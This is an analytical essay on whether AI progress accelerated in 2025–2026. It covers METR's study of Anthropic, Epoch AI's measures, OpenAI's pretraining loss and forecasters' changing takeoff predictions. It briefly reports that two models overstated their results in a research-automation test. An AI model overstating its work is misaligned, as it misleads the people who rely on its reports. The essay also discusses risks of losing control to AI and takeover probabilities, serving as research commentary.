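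GPT-4's time horizon was 33 times as long as GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 27 times as long as GPT-4's. Lovely thought this suggested a relative slowdown, but the first increase took 34 months and the second took 29, so the doubling time fell slightly, from about 6.7 months to 6.1. Transformer likewise described GPT-5 as a perfect fit for METR's exponential trend. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Dean Ball, who had just left the White House, said he thought the improvement from April 2024 to April 2025 was bigger than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

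Still, people who had used o3 had some reason to be disappointed. GPT-5's time horizon was about 1.5 times as long as o3's, a little over half a doubling in just under four months. That is closer to METR's old seven-month doubling time than to the faster pace of 2024 and 2025. Greenblatt noted that the year's data could reflect a single bump when o3 came out, followed by progress at closer to the historical rate. METR had also just found that code from AI agents often passed automatic tests but was not usable without further work. The replies were right that AI had not hit a wall, but they gave no reason to expect a sudden takeoff, because a model that was on trend was consistent with both sides' views.

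### How Washington took it

The disappointment spread quickly among policymakers. Lovely quotes Dave Kasten, an AI safety advocate, who was struck by how many people in Washington were already asking what would happen "now that GPT-5 is a failure". Mowshowitz adds that, by Kasten's account, many of them barely used AI. The Financial Times reported that, according to analysts, Washington no longer considered artificial general intelligence a risk and was focusing on spreading American chips and models around the world. A think-tank researcher told the paper that this change in policy probably reflected a different belief about how likely a "hard" takeoff was.

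The same month, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell AI chips to China in exchange for 15 per cent of the proceeds. Lovely presented the decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H20 chip as one of the real consequences of the story that AI was stalling. Mowshowitz doubted that GPT-5 had caused much, and thought it had given people who already wanted this policy a new talking point. The order of events supports him, since the administration had already made a chip deal with the United Arab Emirates and Sacks had long described the race with China in terms of market share, although a new talking point can still make a policy harder for opponents to change.

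The episode is awkward for people who expect gradual progress to serve as a warning. AI had improved about as steadily as they could have hoped, but some of the people this was supposed to alert concluded that there was little to prepare for. In May 2023 Altman had told Congress that releasing models step by step gives people and institutions time to adjust. By 2025 releases were so frequent that each advance looked small, and Transformer warned that this could give officials such as Sacks a false sense of security.

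### The three observations by late 2026

The leading models stayed close together. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding, the part of a program that users see. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that it cost roughly 40 per cent less and that Moonshot planned to make it an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. In December the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed one. Epoch AI had put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. In 2025 Sacks had described open models as offering 80 to 90 per cent of the capability for 10 to 20 per cent of the cost. Kimi K3 came closer than that in capability,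 but the saving was much smaller.

Companies also continued to overtake one another. Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model to lead the front-end coding ranking that Sacks followed, and Anthropic's annualized revenue passed OpenAI's during 2026.

The claim that AI companies were specialising held up less well. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, dates an inflection point for coding agents to November 2025, when Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 made them noticeably more useful. This was three months after the headlines about a slowdown. Instead of dividing the field between them, the two companies were competing in coding, the speciality most useful for AI research.

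None of this refuted the view Sacks had declared wrong. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, found in November that many people working on AI and its safety had come to share it. They expected AI to automate most of the work of building better AI within a few years, and progress to speed up dramatically after that.

Sacks kept to his policy conclusions. In November 2025 he attributed the public's dislike of AI to a "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025). At Davos in January 2026 he worried that pessimism and a large number of state laws could make America lose the AI race, according to *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'* (Bove, 2026). Reuters reported that he left his White House post in March to become co-chair of the president's council of science advisers. In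 September he told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026).

In these remarks he never took back what he had written about takeoff, and events had not forced him or other accelerationists to do so. Several companies were still close together, so accelerationists could have repeated the argument almost unchanged. They could keep repeating it until some company's AI began to improve itself without much human help, since people who expect a sudden takeoff predict that the argument will fail only at that point.

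Sacks was less comfortable with close competition when the competitor was Chinese. In 2025 he had called the clustering of leading models good news and cited the close race as protection against a runaway AI. He later found Kimi K3's scores "concerning" and blamed American regulation, Axios reported. By September he was asking why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down, according to *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026). The companies' chief executives cited the same close race as their reason for not slowing down, saying they feared that China would catch up.

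## Measured acceleration in 2026

In 2026, researchers began to measure whether AI was speeding up its own development, first from public test scores and later from inside a leading AI company.

### Epoch AI's four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) addresses the preliminary question of whether AI was improving faster than before. It covers four measures: METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale; an index of mathematics tests; WeirdML, a test of writing machine-learning programs; and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score.

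An index makes it possible to compare models that took different tests. For mathematics, Epoch AI gave each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, and assumed that:

chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The parameter a measures how sharply a question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. Ability has no natural unit, so Epoch AI set the scale to give Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5, released a little over a year later, 150, in line with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

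Epoch AI then fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data and compared how well each predicted scores over the next six months, repeating this as it added later AI models. The curves ranged from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. This is a harder test than fitting all the data at once, because a flexible curve can match past scores closely and still forecast badly.

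There was strong evidence that progress had sped up on every measure except WeirdML. The best forecasts overall came from separate straight lines for ordinary and reasoning models, with a jump between them and a slope two to three times as steep for reasoning models. WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers had not focused on in recent training. It also had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, which makes a change hard to detect.

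People developed reasoning models, so this acceleration could have happened without AI speeding up its own development. Two straight lines describe a single change of pace, whereas an intelligence explosion would produce a curve that keeps getting steeper. However, several curves of that kind predicted individual measures about as well as two straight lines did, and Epoch AI could not settle on one. The measures that accelerated mostly concern programming and mathematics, the fields best suited to reinforcement learning.

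### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR looked for the cause at Anthropic, where its staff worked from 12 August to 29 October 2026, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures, which come from AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, and compare the year after October 2025 with the 19 months before.

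| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 |
| 95% interval for the main estimate | 1.5–2.8 |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1–2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. The uncertainty at the low end comes more from the choice of analysis than from statistical error, since at least one alternative analysis gives almost no acceleration.

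The data are also consistent with a single jump accounting for part of the change. Mowshowitz notes that public models alone could be read as showing one step up at Anthropic's Mythos model and an otherwise unchanged pace. Including unreleased models makes that reading much harder to defend, and new internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, fits the points quite well.

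A larger training run could cause such a jump. The forum post *Over eight months of progress in two* speculates that Anthropic used about 10²⁷ operations to train Mythos, in which case progress might slow again as compute returned to its trend. METR was confident, though, that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Kaplan (2026), who can see the real figures as Anthropic's chief science officer, adds in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10²⁶ operations and that outsiders have typically guessed too high.

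### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, but called this substantially uncertain. The evidence it could give publicly did little more than rule out compute as the cause. That leaves better methods as the likely source of the gains, but doesn't separate AI's contribution to those methods from people's. METR also thought that factors other than AI had probably influenced the first speed-up in late 2025.

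Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so that it would not help competitors. METR said much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. The 80 per cent figure is therefore the considered opinion of a few people who saw the data, and outsiders cannot check it.

Taken at face value, METR's main estimate implies that AI multiplied Anthropic's pace of progress by about 1.6, less than double. In that estimate, Anthropic is moving at 1.9 times its old pace, and AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9. Without AI, the pace would be 1.18 times the old one, and 1.9/1.18 is about 1.6.

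Anthropic's figures on delegated work fit a large AI contribution late in the year better than an early one. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* reports that by August 2026 AI completed 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. Under Davidson's simplified formula, automating 1 per cent of research tasks speeds up research by at most 2 per cent, and automating 26 per cent by at most 83 per cent. AI also helps with tasks that people supervise closely, so the total speedup could be larger. But delegated work can hardly explain why Anthropic's scores began rising faster in October 2025.

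The writer nostalgebraist offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a long-running forum thread. Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 might be the same effect of large-scale reasoning training that OpenAI's models had shown a year earlier. Epoch AI found that the best models began improving about twice as fast in 2024. Nearly all of that change came from OpenAI, while Anthropic's models showed no such break until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. Because each company had sped up only once, the industry's leading edge was moving at about twice its original pace, not four times.

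A late arrival of reasoning training would also help explain why METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included every developer, since the earlier period would already include OpenAI's faster progress. METR also suggested that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. A late arrival of reasoning training does not rule out a large contribution from AI by autumn 2026, but it makes the doubled slope weaker evidence of a feedback loop.

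Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress that is plausibly due to AI, so the exact multiple matters to the company. In August it said in a public document that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but says they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

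METR took no payment for the study, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions. These facts don't show that the estimate is wrong, but they make a second study at another company more valuable than a closer reading of this one.

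### The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

Later in November, OpenAI published some of its own figures, showing how well 13 of its models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, predicted a fixed sample of the company's code after pre-training alone. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws predict a slowdown instead. If loss follows the kind of curve that OpenAI used to forecast GPT-4, each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the remaining reducible loss, so steady growth in compute brings smaller and smaller gains.

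In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a reader who posts as gw thought Cotra and colleagues had left out the most likely explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years. Around March 2026 it finished a model, code-named Spud, that its president Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, OpenAI solved its problems, applied what it had learned in the meantime, and then caught up on scale with computers it already had.

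The timing fits gw's explanation, but the size of the fall needs more explaining. At the new rate, the loss falls by about 0.12 in nine months, which would have taken over five years at the old rate. Two years of delayed work could account for all of that only if each year's work lowered the loss nearly three times as much as the average year from 2022 to 2025 did. This is possible, since the stall pulled that average down and OpenAI was making its models larger. But a backlog eventually runs out, so a continued fall at this rate through 2027 would count against gw's explanation.

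Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss broke its trend while the ECI and another capability index did not. As an explanation, METR's researchers suggested in December that models differ in how well they use several tokens of output. Loss measures how well a model predicts the next token, whereas a reasoning model can work through a test question over thousands of tokens. A large gain in next-token prediction therefore need not bring an equal gain on test questions.

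Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in reply and made the related point that loss leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. Depending on the measure, progress either sped up sevenfold or showed no clear break.

### What the mathematics results add

The change was most abrupt in mathematics. In July 2025, AI matched the best school-age mathematicians. The following May, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which had been open since 1946. In the autumn, AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in 88 hours, and in November mathematicians using AI proved the Riemann hypothesis. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, an analysis published on the forum LessWrong in early December, djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, sixteen times the previous record rate of four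 in a year.

That jump is far larger than any on METR's graph, but the measure exaggerates it for the same reason that exact match exaggerated the jumps in arithmetic. Each problem counts as either solved or unsolved, and mathematicians had already removed every problem they could solve from the list. An AI that improved steadily would score zero until it passed the best mathematicians, and would then solve many problems in a short time.

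Yudkowsky had described much the same pattern. The results also count against his expectation, formed after GPT-4, that AI would spend longer near human level. In mathematics, AI took ten months to go from an olympiad gold medal to solving a problem that professionals had been unable to solve for eighty years.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI research will go the same way. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, quotes Patel's argument that both fields reward persistence and connecting ideas from neighbouring areas, and that both let a developer check answers and give AI thousands of rounds of practice. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030 but concedes that current models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities.

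The weak point of the comparison is that a computer can check a formal proof cheaply, while an idea for training AI may need an expensive experiment. What works in a small model can also fail in a large one. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, even though they already knew of the method.

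The test covers only one invention, and a research group can benefit greatly from AI that runs experiments well but invents little. But it suggests that in autumn 2026 people were still supplying many of the ideas behind Anthropic's faster progress. METR similarly concluded that AI at Anthropic could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers there described "signs of life".

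### Cotra's extrapolation

The day after METR published its study, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra inferred this effect on individual researchers from the overall pace. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the study and had not seen the redacted evidence.

Progress in effective compute comes from larger training runs and better algorithms. Suppose each contributes one unit a year, for a total of two. If training runs keep growing at the old rate, doubling the total to four requires three units from algorithms, so algorithmic progress has to triple. If algorithms had been contributing two-thirds of the total, their contribution would have to grow 2.5-fold. Cotra uses a range of two- to threefold to allow for doubt about how much of the speed-up is due to AI.

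Better algorithms in turn require researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so that the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of their product. If computing power for experiments does not grow any faster, doubling the rate requires four times as much labour, and tripling it requires nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, which raises the figure, perhaps to ten. Anthropic's employees estimated their own speed-up at about twelvefold.

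Redwood Research's spring post *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a similar conversion, estimating that a fourfold speed-up in labour would make AI progress 1.75 times as fast. Its author thought at the time that Anthropic was very unlikely to have achieved such a speed-up. The two calculations agree partly because they make similar assumptions. If experiments matter more than labour, the same overall acceleration requires a larger speed-up in labour, which would make the employees' estimate look too low or METR's attribution too high.

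Cotra then asks what happens if the acceleration compounds. In the simplest extrapolation, superintelligence arrives within a year. That result depends on how much each further gain speeds up research. If research starts at twice the old pace, what used to be a year's progress takes six months. If each gain of that size multiplies the pace by m, the next one takes 6/m months, the one after that 6/m², and so on.

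| Effect of each old year's worth of progress on the pace | Time for five old years' worth | Time for unlimited progress |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by 20% (m = 0.8) | 49 months | Never |
| Stays the same (m = 1) | 30 months | Never |
| Rises by 20% (m = 1.2) | 22 months | 36 months |
| Rises by 50% (m = 1.5) | 16 months | 18 months |
| Doubles (m = 2) | 12 months | 12 months |

No real process makes unlimited progress, and nobody knows how many years of progress at the old pace separate today's models from superintelligence. But unless the gap is only about two such years, a forecast as short as a year requires an assumption near the bottom of the table. A doubled pace by itself doesn't support one assumption over another. If Anthropic's scores have risen in a roughly straight line since the break, as nostalgebraist describes, the pace after October 2025 was higher than before but not visibly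 increasing, which corresponds to m = 1.

Cotra partly answers this by arguing that, because discoveries get harder, AI must contribute more every month just to hold the new pace, so progress can follow a straight line even while the speed-up in labour grows. That seems right, and it means that AI's contribution is growing quickly. But discoveries will keep getting harder, so it doesn't follow that the contribution will start to grow faster than the difficulty. A year of noisy scores is also too short to tell a straight line from one that has just begun to bend.

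### Naam and the strength of the loop

Ramez Naam, a technologist and science-fiction writer who is usually very optimistic about technology, also focused on whether acceleration compounds. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimated in September that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He accepted that AI was helping to improve AI, but argued that AI research has sharply diminishing returns, so keeping up the pace takes exponentially more computing power and money.

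In the simplest model of such a loop, each gain produces another gain r times as large, and so on. If r is below 1, the gains add up to 1/(1 − r) times what people and hardware would have achieved alone, and progress settles at a faster but constant pace. If r is 1 or more, the loop sustains itself and the pace keeps rising.

On this reading, Naam's estimate puts r between 0.1 and 0.2, so AI would speed up progress by 11 to 25 per cent. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a similar speed-up of 15 to 30 per cent for 2026. METR's central figures, on which AI multiplied Anthropic's progress by about 1.6, imply an r of about 0.4, which is two to four times Naam's estimate but well below 1. Even a loop that doubled the pace of progress would need an r of only 0.5 and would never run away.

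Naam also wrote that there was no sign of acceleration, but Epoch AI had already found acceleration in April, and METR found more in data that Naam could not have seen. The argument about diminishing returns doesn't depend on Naam's claim. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Smith summarises, agree that progress has accelerated but find that each unit of progress requires more research spending than the last. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely.

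The value of r may change. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three stages: better AI provides more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Anthropic's experience suggests that the first stage is strong, since a moderate rise in test scores brought a large increase in labour. It is also evidence against some economists' view that extra labour would achieve almost nothing without extra computing power. But Davidson thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could become a serious limit later, and some new methods may be discoverable only in ever larger training runs.

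Davidson adds that people who doubt METR's attribution must still explain the acceleration. If AI did not supply the extra effort, the effort people were already making must have produced more than expected, which strengthens the third stage of the loop. The reply that best fits nostalgebraist's account is that reasoning training was an unusually good discovery and research will not keep yielding others like it.

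Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who is sceptical of an intelligence explosion, thinks human work will keep limiting the loop. In Anthropic's chart of automated work, the highest level, apparently full autonomy on a task, was still at zero. Even if AI eventually does every task that people can specify, Narayanan expects no sudden change, because people will still do the essential but hard-to-define work between tasks. The precedent is software, where AI came to write nearly all the code at many companies, but they shipped products only moderately faster. The remaining human work also limits the pace in Davidson's model, but Davidson expects AI to take over that work eventually. Narayanan expects much of it to remain and wants regulators to make sure that it does.

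### Whether the explosion is the right question

Noah Smith, an economist and blogger who published Naam's essay, was agnostic about its conclusion. Smith wrote in the introduction that the AI of 2040 would look godlike whether or not an explosion came in 2027. By November, Smith thought that people in San Francisco focused too much on recursive self-improvement when they debated safety. An AI that reaches superhuman ability over ten years can still displace workers or help somebody build a weapon, so many precautions are worth taking whether takeoff is gradual or sudden. But the speed of takeoff affects whether people can find the faults in one system before its successor arrives, and a precaution that takes five years to prepare is useless if takeoff lasts one year.

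People who want faster AI development also found reasons for calm in slow adoption. When METR's results for Mythos Preview caused excitement in May, the pro-growth newsletter Faster, Please! responded with *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, which argued that a new autonomy record would not by itself persuade American companies to hand over control. This is a good reason to expect AI to affect most businesses gradually, but AI companies can use their models for AI research without waiting for customers to adopt them. In September, a post that Smith reproduced quoted Noam Brown as saying that OpenAI gave AI that can do AI research priority over models that sell.

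Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry on 12 September to slow down, while METR's staff were still at the company collecting the data that showed it was speeding up.

### A doubled pace on each view

Christiano had expected a stage like this one, with AI that was useful but still mediocre at improving AI. A jump from no effect on research to a hundredfold speedup between two releases would have been strong evidence against him. A year at about double the old pace therefore gives some support to the gradualist view. If a gradualist would have given such a year a 90 per cent chance, and a proponent of sudden takeoff 60 per cent, the likelihood ratio is 1.5 in favour of gradual takeoff.

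The measured acceleration is also compatible with a sudden takeoff, as Yudkowsky's analogy of a nuclear pile shows. A pile in which each neutron produces half a successor on average cannot sustain a reaction, but it doubles the number of neutrons that an outside source supplies. At 0.9 successors, it multiplies them by ten. The physicists in Chicago saw the count climb as they approached the critical point. A doubled pace of AI research could likewise come from a feedback loop that will stay at its present strength or from one that is still getting stronger. METR's figure is for a company where people still did most of the research, but an explosion depends on how strong the loop will be once AI does nearly all of it.

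By Christiano's economic test, the same measurement is evidence for sudden takeoff, because AI revenue in late 2026 was only about 0.2 per cent of world output and was growing more slowly than in the spring. Even if the pace stays at double, the economy has half as long to respond before superintelligence arrives, and it has less time still if the pace keeps rising. AI research can therefore speed up gradually, much as Christiano described, and still produce a takeoff that is sudden by his test.

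## Who changed their forecasts, and because of what

METR published its study of Anthropic on 5 November 2026, and over the next two weeks several well-known forecasters said they now expected powerful AI sooner. A statement like theirs may be an update, which is a change in a stated probability or forecast in response to evidence. Or it may be closer to absorption, in which someone fits an observation they hadn't predicted into a view they keep unchanged. To tell the two apart, a reader can check whether the person had a prediction on record, whether a stated probability then changed, and whether the change concerned takeoff or only timelines.

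Someone whose recorded prediction came true has no need to change their forecast. Fitting an event into an existing view afterward isn't always a mistake either, since Byrnes was right that a theory need not predict everything. But it gives outsiders no new reason to trust the view.

Many announcements of changed forecasts give only the direction of the change. In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, Häggström (2026) describes shortening his timelines again because transformative events may well come within months rather than years, but he doesn't give the before and after probabilities that would show how far he moved.

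The third check is the hardest to apply, because popular headline figures combine the date when AI automates AI research with what happens afterwards. The chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 is the chance that AI automates AI research in time, multiplied by the chance that an explosion then follows before the deadline. A forecaster who puts the total at 20 per cent may give automation 25 per cent and a subsequent explosion 80 per cent, or the reverse. In the first case, if news raises the forecaster's estimate for automation to 50 per cent, the total doubles to 40 per cent, though the forecaster has learned nothing about what happens after automation.

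### The AI 2027 forecasters

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, have left unusually complete records of their forecasts. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the dates by which each thought there was a 50% chance of AGI. AGI here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last three rows of the table come from the project's later updates, and the April dates are approximate.

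| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | — |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | — |
| November 2020 | 2030 | — |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022, before ChatGPT | 2029 | 2050 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | — |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 2027, then 2028 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
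| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2033 |
| August 2026 | Slightly sooner | Slightly sooner |
| November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 (range across the group) | The same range |

Kokotajlo's biggest change came in 2020, two years before ChatGPT. The early figures are rough because the project inferred the first two from his answers to a different question, and his November 2020 figure was for a "point of no return" rather than AGI. His median also fell from 2029 to 2027 around the time of ChatGPT's release, but the project connects this with his joining OpenAI.

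Lifland made his first big change because he had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks, the mathematics test MATH and the exam collection MMLU, as he wrote in July 2022. He no longer remembers exactly why he had moved his forecast to 2038 by January 2024, though he suspects it was because of GPT-4 and other faster-than-expected progress. He thinks he moved it to 2035 in summer 2024 at least partly because he was spending time with people who had shorter timelines.

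Other people's opinions can be evidence, but when the members of a group all move towards one another's views, they may count the same evidence several times. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who calls himself a moderate, made a related complaint that September in *Where I stand on RSI* (Lambert, 2026), which is about recursive self-improvement. He argued that the competitive culture of AI companies in San Francisco amplifies any worry about AI, and he recalled loud debates in 2023 and 2024 about risks that did not appear when predicted. This amplification may explain why many people changed their minds together, but it doesn't show whether they were right to.

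During 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their dates later. Kokotajlo was convinced by an argument about the gaps between benchmarks and real work, and suspected that the slowdown in pre-training had made him more open to it. Lifland corrected errors in the group's forecasting model and took account of evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. In December the group published a new model, and newspapers reported that the end of humanity described in *AI 2027* was now forecast for a later date.

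Those newspaper reports exaggerated the change by comparing the authors' earlier mode of 2027, the single most likely year, with a new median, the date with even odds on either side. When a forecast has a long tail of later dates, the median falls after the mode even if nobody has changed their mind. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median had already reached 2028 by publication, and other members of the team had later medians. From April 2025 to January 2026, his median moved by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half.

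By spring they were moving their forecasts earlier. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that progress in coding had been faster than they expected. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of how long METR's time horizon takes to double from five and a half months to four. He had thought that AI would need an 80 per cent time horizon of three years to automate coding, but Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him enough to lower this to one year. The lower requirement removes 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at his new rate. His median for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

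The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved its median forecasts for automated coding and AGI earlier by roughly the same amount, about a year and a half. This changed the timelines but left the predicted time between the two milestones about the same.

Slow progress before takeoff need not mean slow progress during it, but the group's grading of its own scenario can blur this distinction. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. Stretching the whole scenario to match delays the start of takeoff and also lengthens it from one year to about 18 months. The group separately estimated the time from full coding automation to superintelligence, with a median of about one year for Kokotajlo and two for Lifland.

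In August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* moved its forecast dates slightly earlier but gave very fast takeoffs a lower probability. The forecasting model had assumed that a new algorithm improves AI immediately, and the update added the time a developer needs to train a model with that algorithm. The expected takeoff became somewhat slower because of this correction, not because of a new AI system. The slightly earlier dates came with other changes in the same update, such as new ways of estimating when AI will automate coding.

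### The November update

The group's largest recent change followed METR's study. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4 per cent.

Their new forecast concerned a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly an AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human ones working without AI. Kokotajlo had given it a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. All the authors now thought it likely to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. This was plainly an update, because their recorded prediction had failed badly and they changed their figures and named the main reason.

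It is harder to tell how much of it concerned takeoff. One of their simplest methods extends the recent pace in a straight line, without further acceleration, and still predicts a superhuman AI researcher by about the end of 2027, but this changes only the date. Another method keeps only the runs of their full model in which AI already speeds up progress 1.7-fold, and gives a median of February 2027. Those runs include the feedback loop, but selecting them treats the 1.7 figure as known, although METR's own range was wide.

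Lifland and colleagues had not worked out why their model was wrong. If it underestimated how much AI helps with coding today, they would mainly need to change their dates. If it underestimated how much AI improves with better research, they would need to change their view of takeoff as well.

Davidson called the study a strong reason to expect AI to automate its own research sooner and a moderate reason to expect an intelligence explosion afterwards. He was less confident of an explosion than *AI 2027* and thought that it "could still go either way". He gave no number for either change in his forecasts, but he explained which part of the evidence led to each.

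### Christiano, Patel, Erdil and the people without numbers

The other public records have more gaps, and the people in them often forecast one event at first and a different one later.

| Person | Earlier position | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | October 2023: 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040 for AI able to build a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors around the sun | November 2026: about one in three for superintelligence within a year, if developers do not slow down |
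| Patel | June 2025: even odds by 2032 on AI that learns on the job as well as office workers do | November 2026: superintelligence by 2030, possibly in 2027 |
| Erdil | April 2025: AI that can replace remote workers in about 2045 or later; an intelligence explosion not plausible | November 2026: full automation by 2040 (median); 10–20% for an intelligence explosion within three years |
| Yudkowsky | 2021: sudden takeoff, with no probability attached | March 2023: "a bit more" time near human level, with no probability attached |
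| Founders of e/acc, Andreessen | 2022 and 2023: a self-reinforcing loop, with no dates or growth rates | No figure to compare |
| Sacks | No earlier forecast of his own to compare | August 2025: called predictions of rapid takeoff wrong, with no probability attached |

Spread evenly, Christiano's 2023 figure for 2030 comes to between 2 and 3 per cent a year. His new figure for a single year is more than ten times that. The comparison is inexact, because the new figure assumes that developers do not slow down, and an AI that people could not control might still be unable to build a Dyson sphere. In the interview with Patel, he also put the risk of AI taking over within a year nearer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent. He had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself.

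Christiano was certainly updating his timelines. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought that Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016, apart from the timing. This seems right about how people would lose control of AI, but superintelligence within a year would leave little time for the economic transformation that Christiano had expected to come first. His new date is therefore a reason to reconsider his old estimate of a 40 to 50 per cent chance of sudden takeoff, but it isn't itself a new estimate of that chance.

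Patel changed his mind about takeoff as well as about when AGI would arrive. In June 2025, in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, 2025), he doubted that AGI was close because language models did not learn on the job as people do. He gave even odds that AI could prepare someone's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and expected progress to slow after 2030 as developers reached the limits of scaling. His doubts came partly from spending perhaps a hundred hours at the Dwarkesh Podcast building small tools for tasks such as tidying transcripts, after which he rated the models five out of ten.

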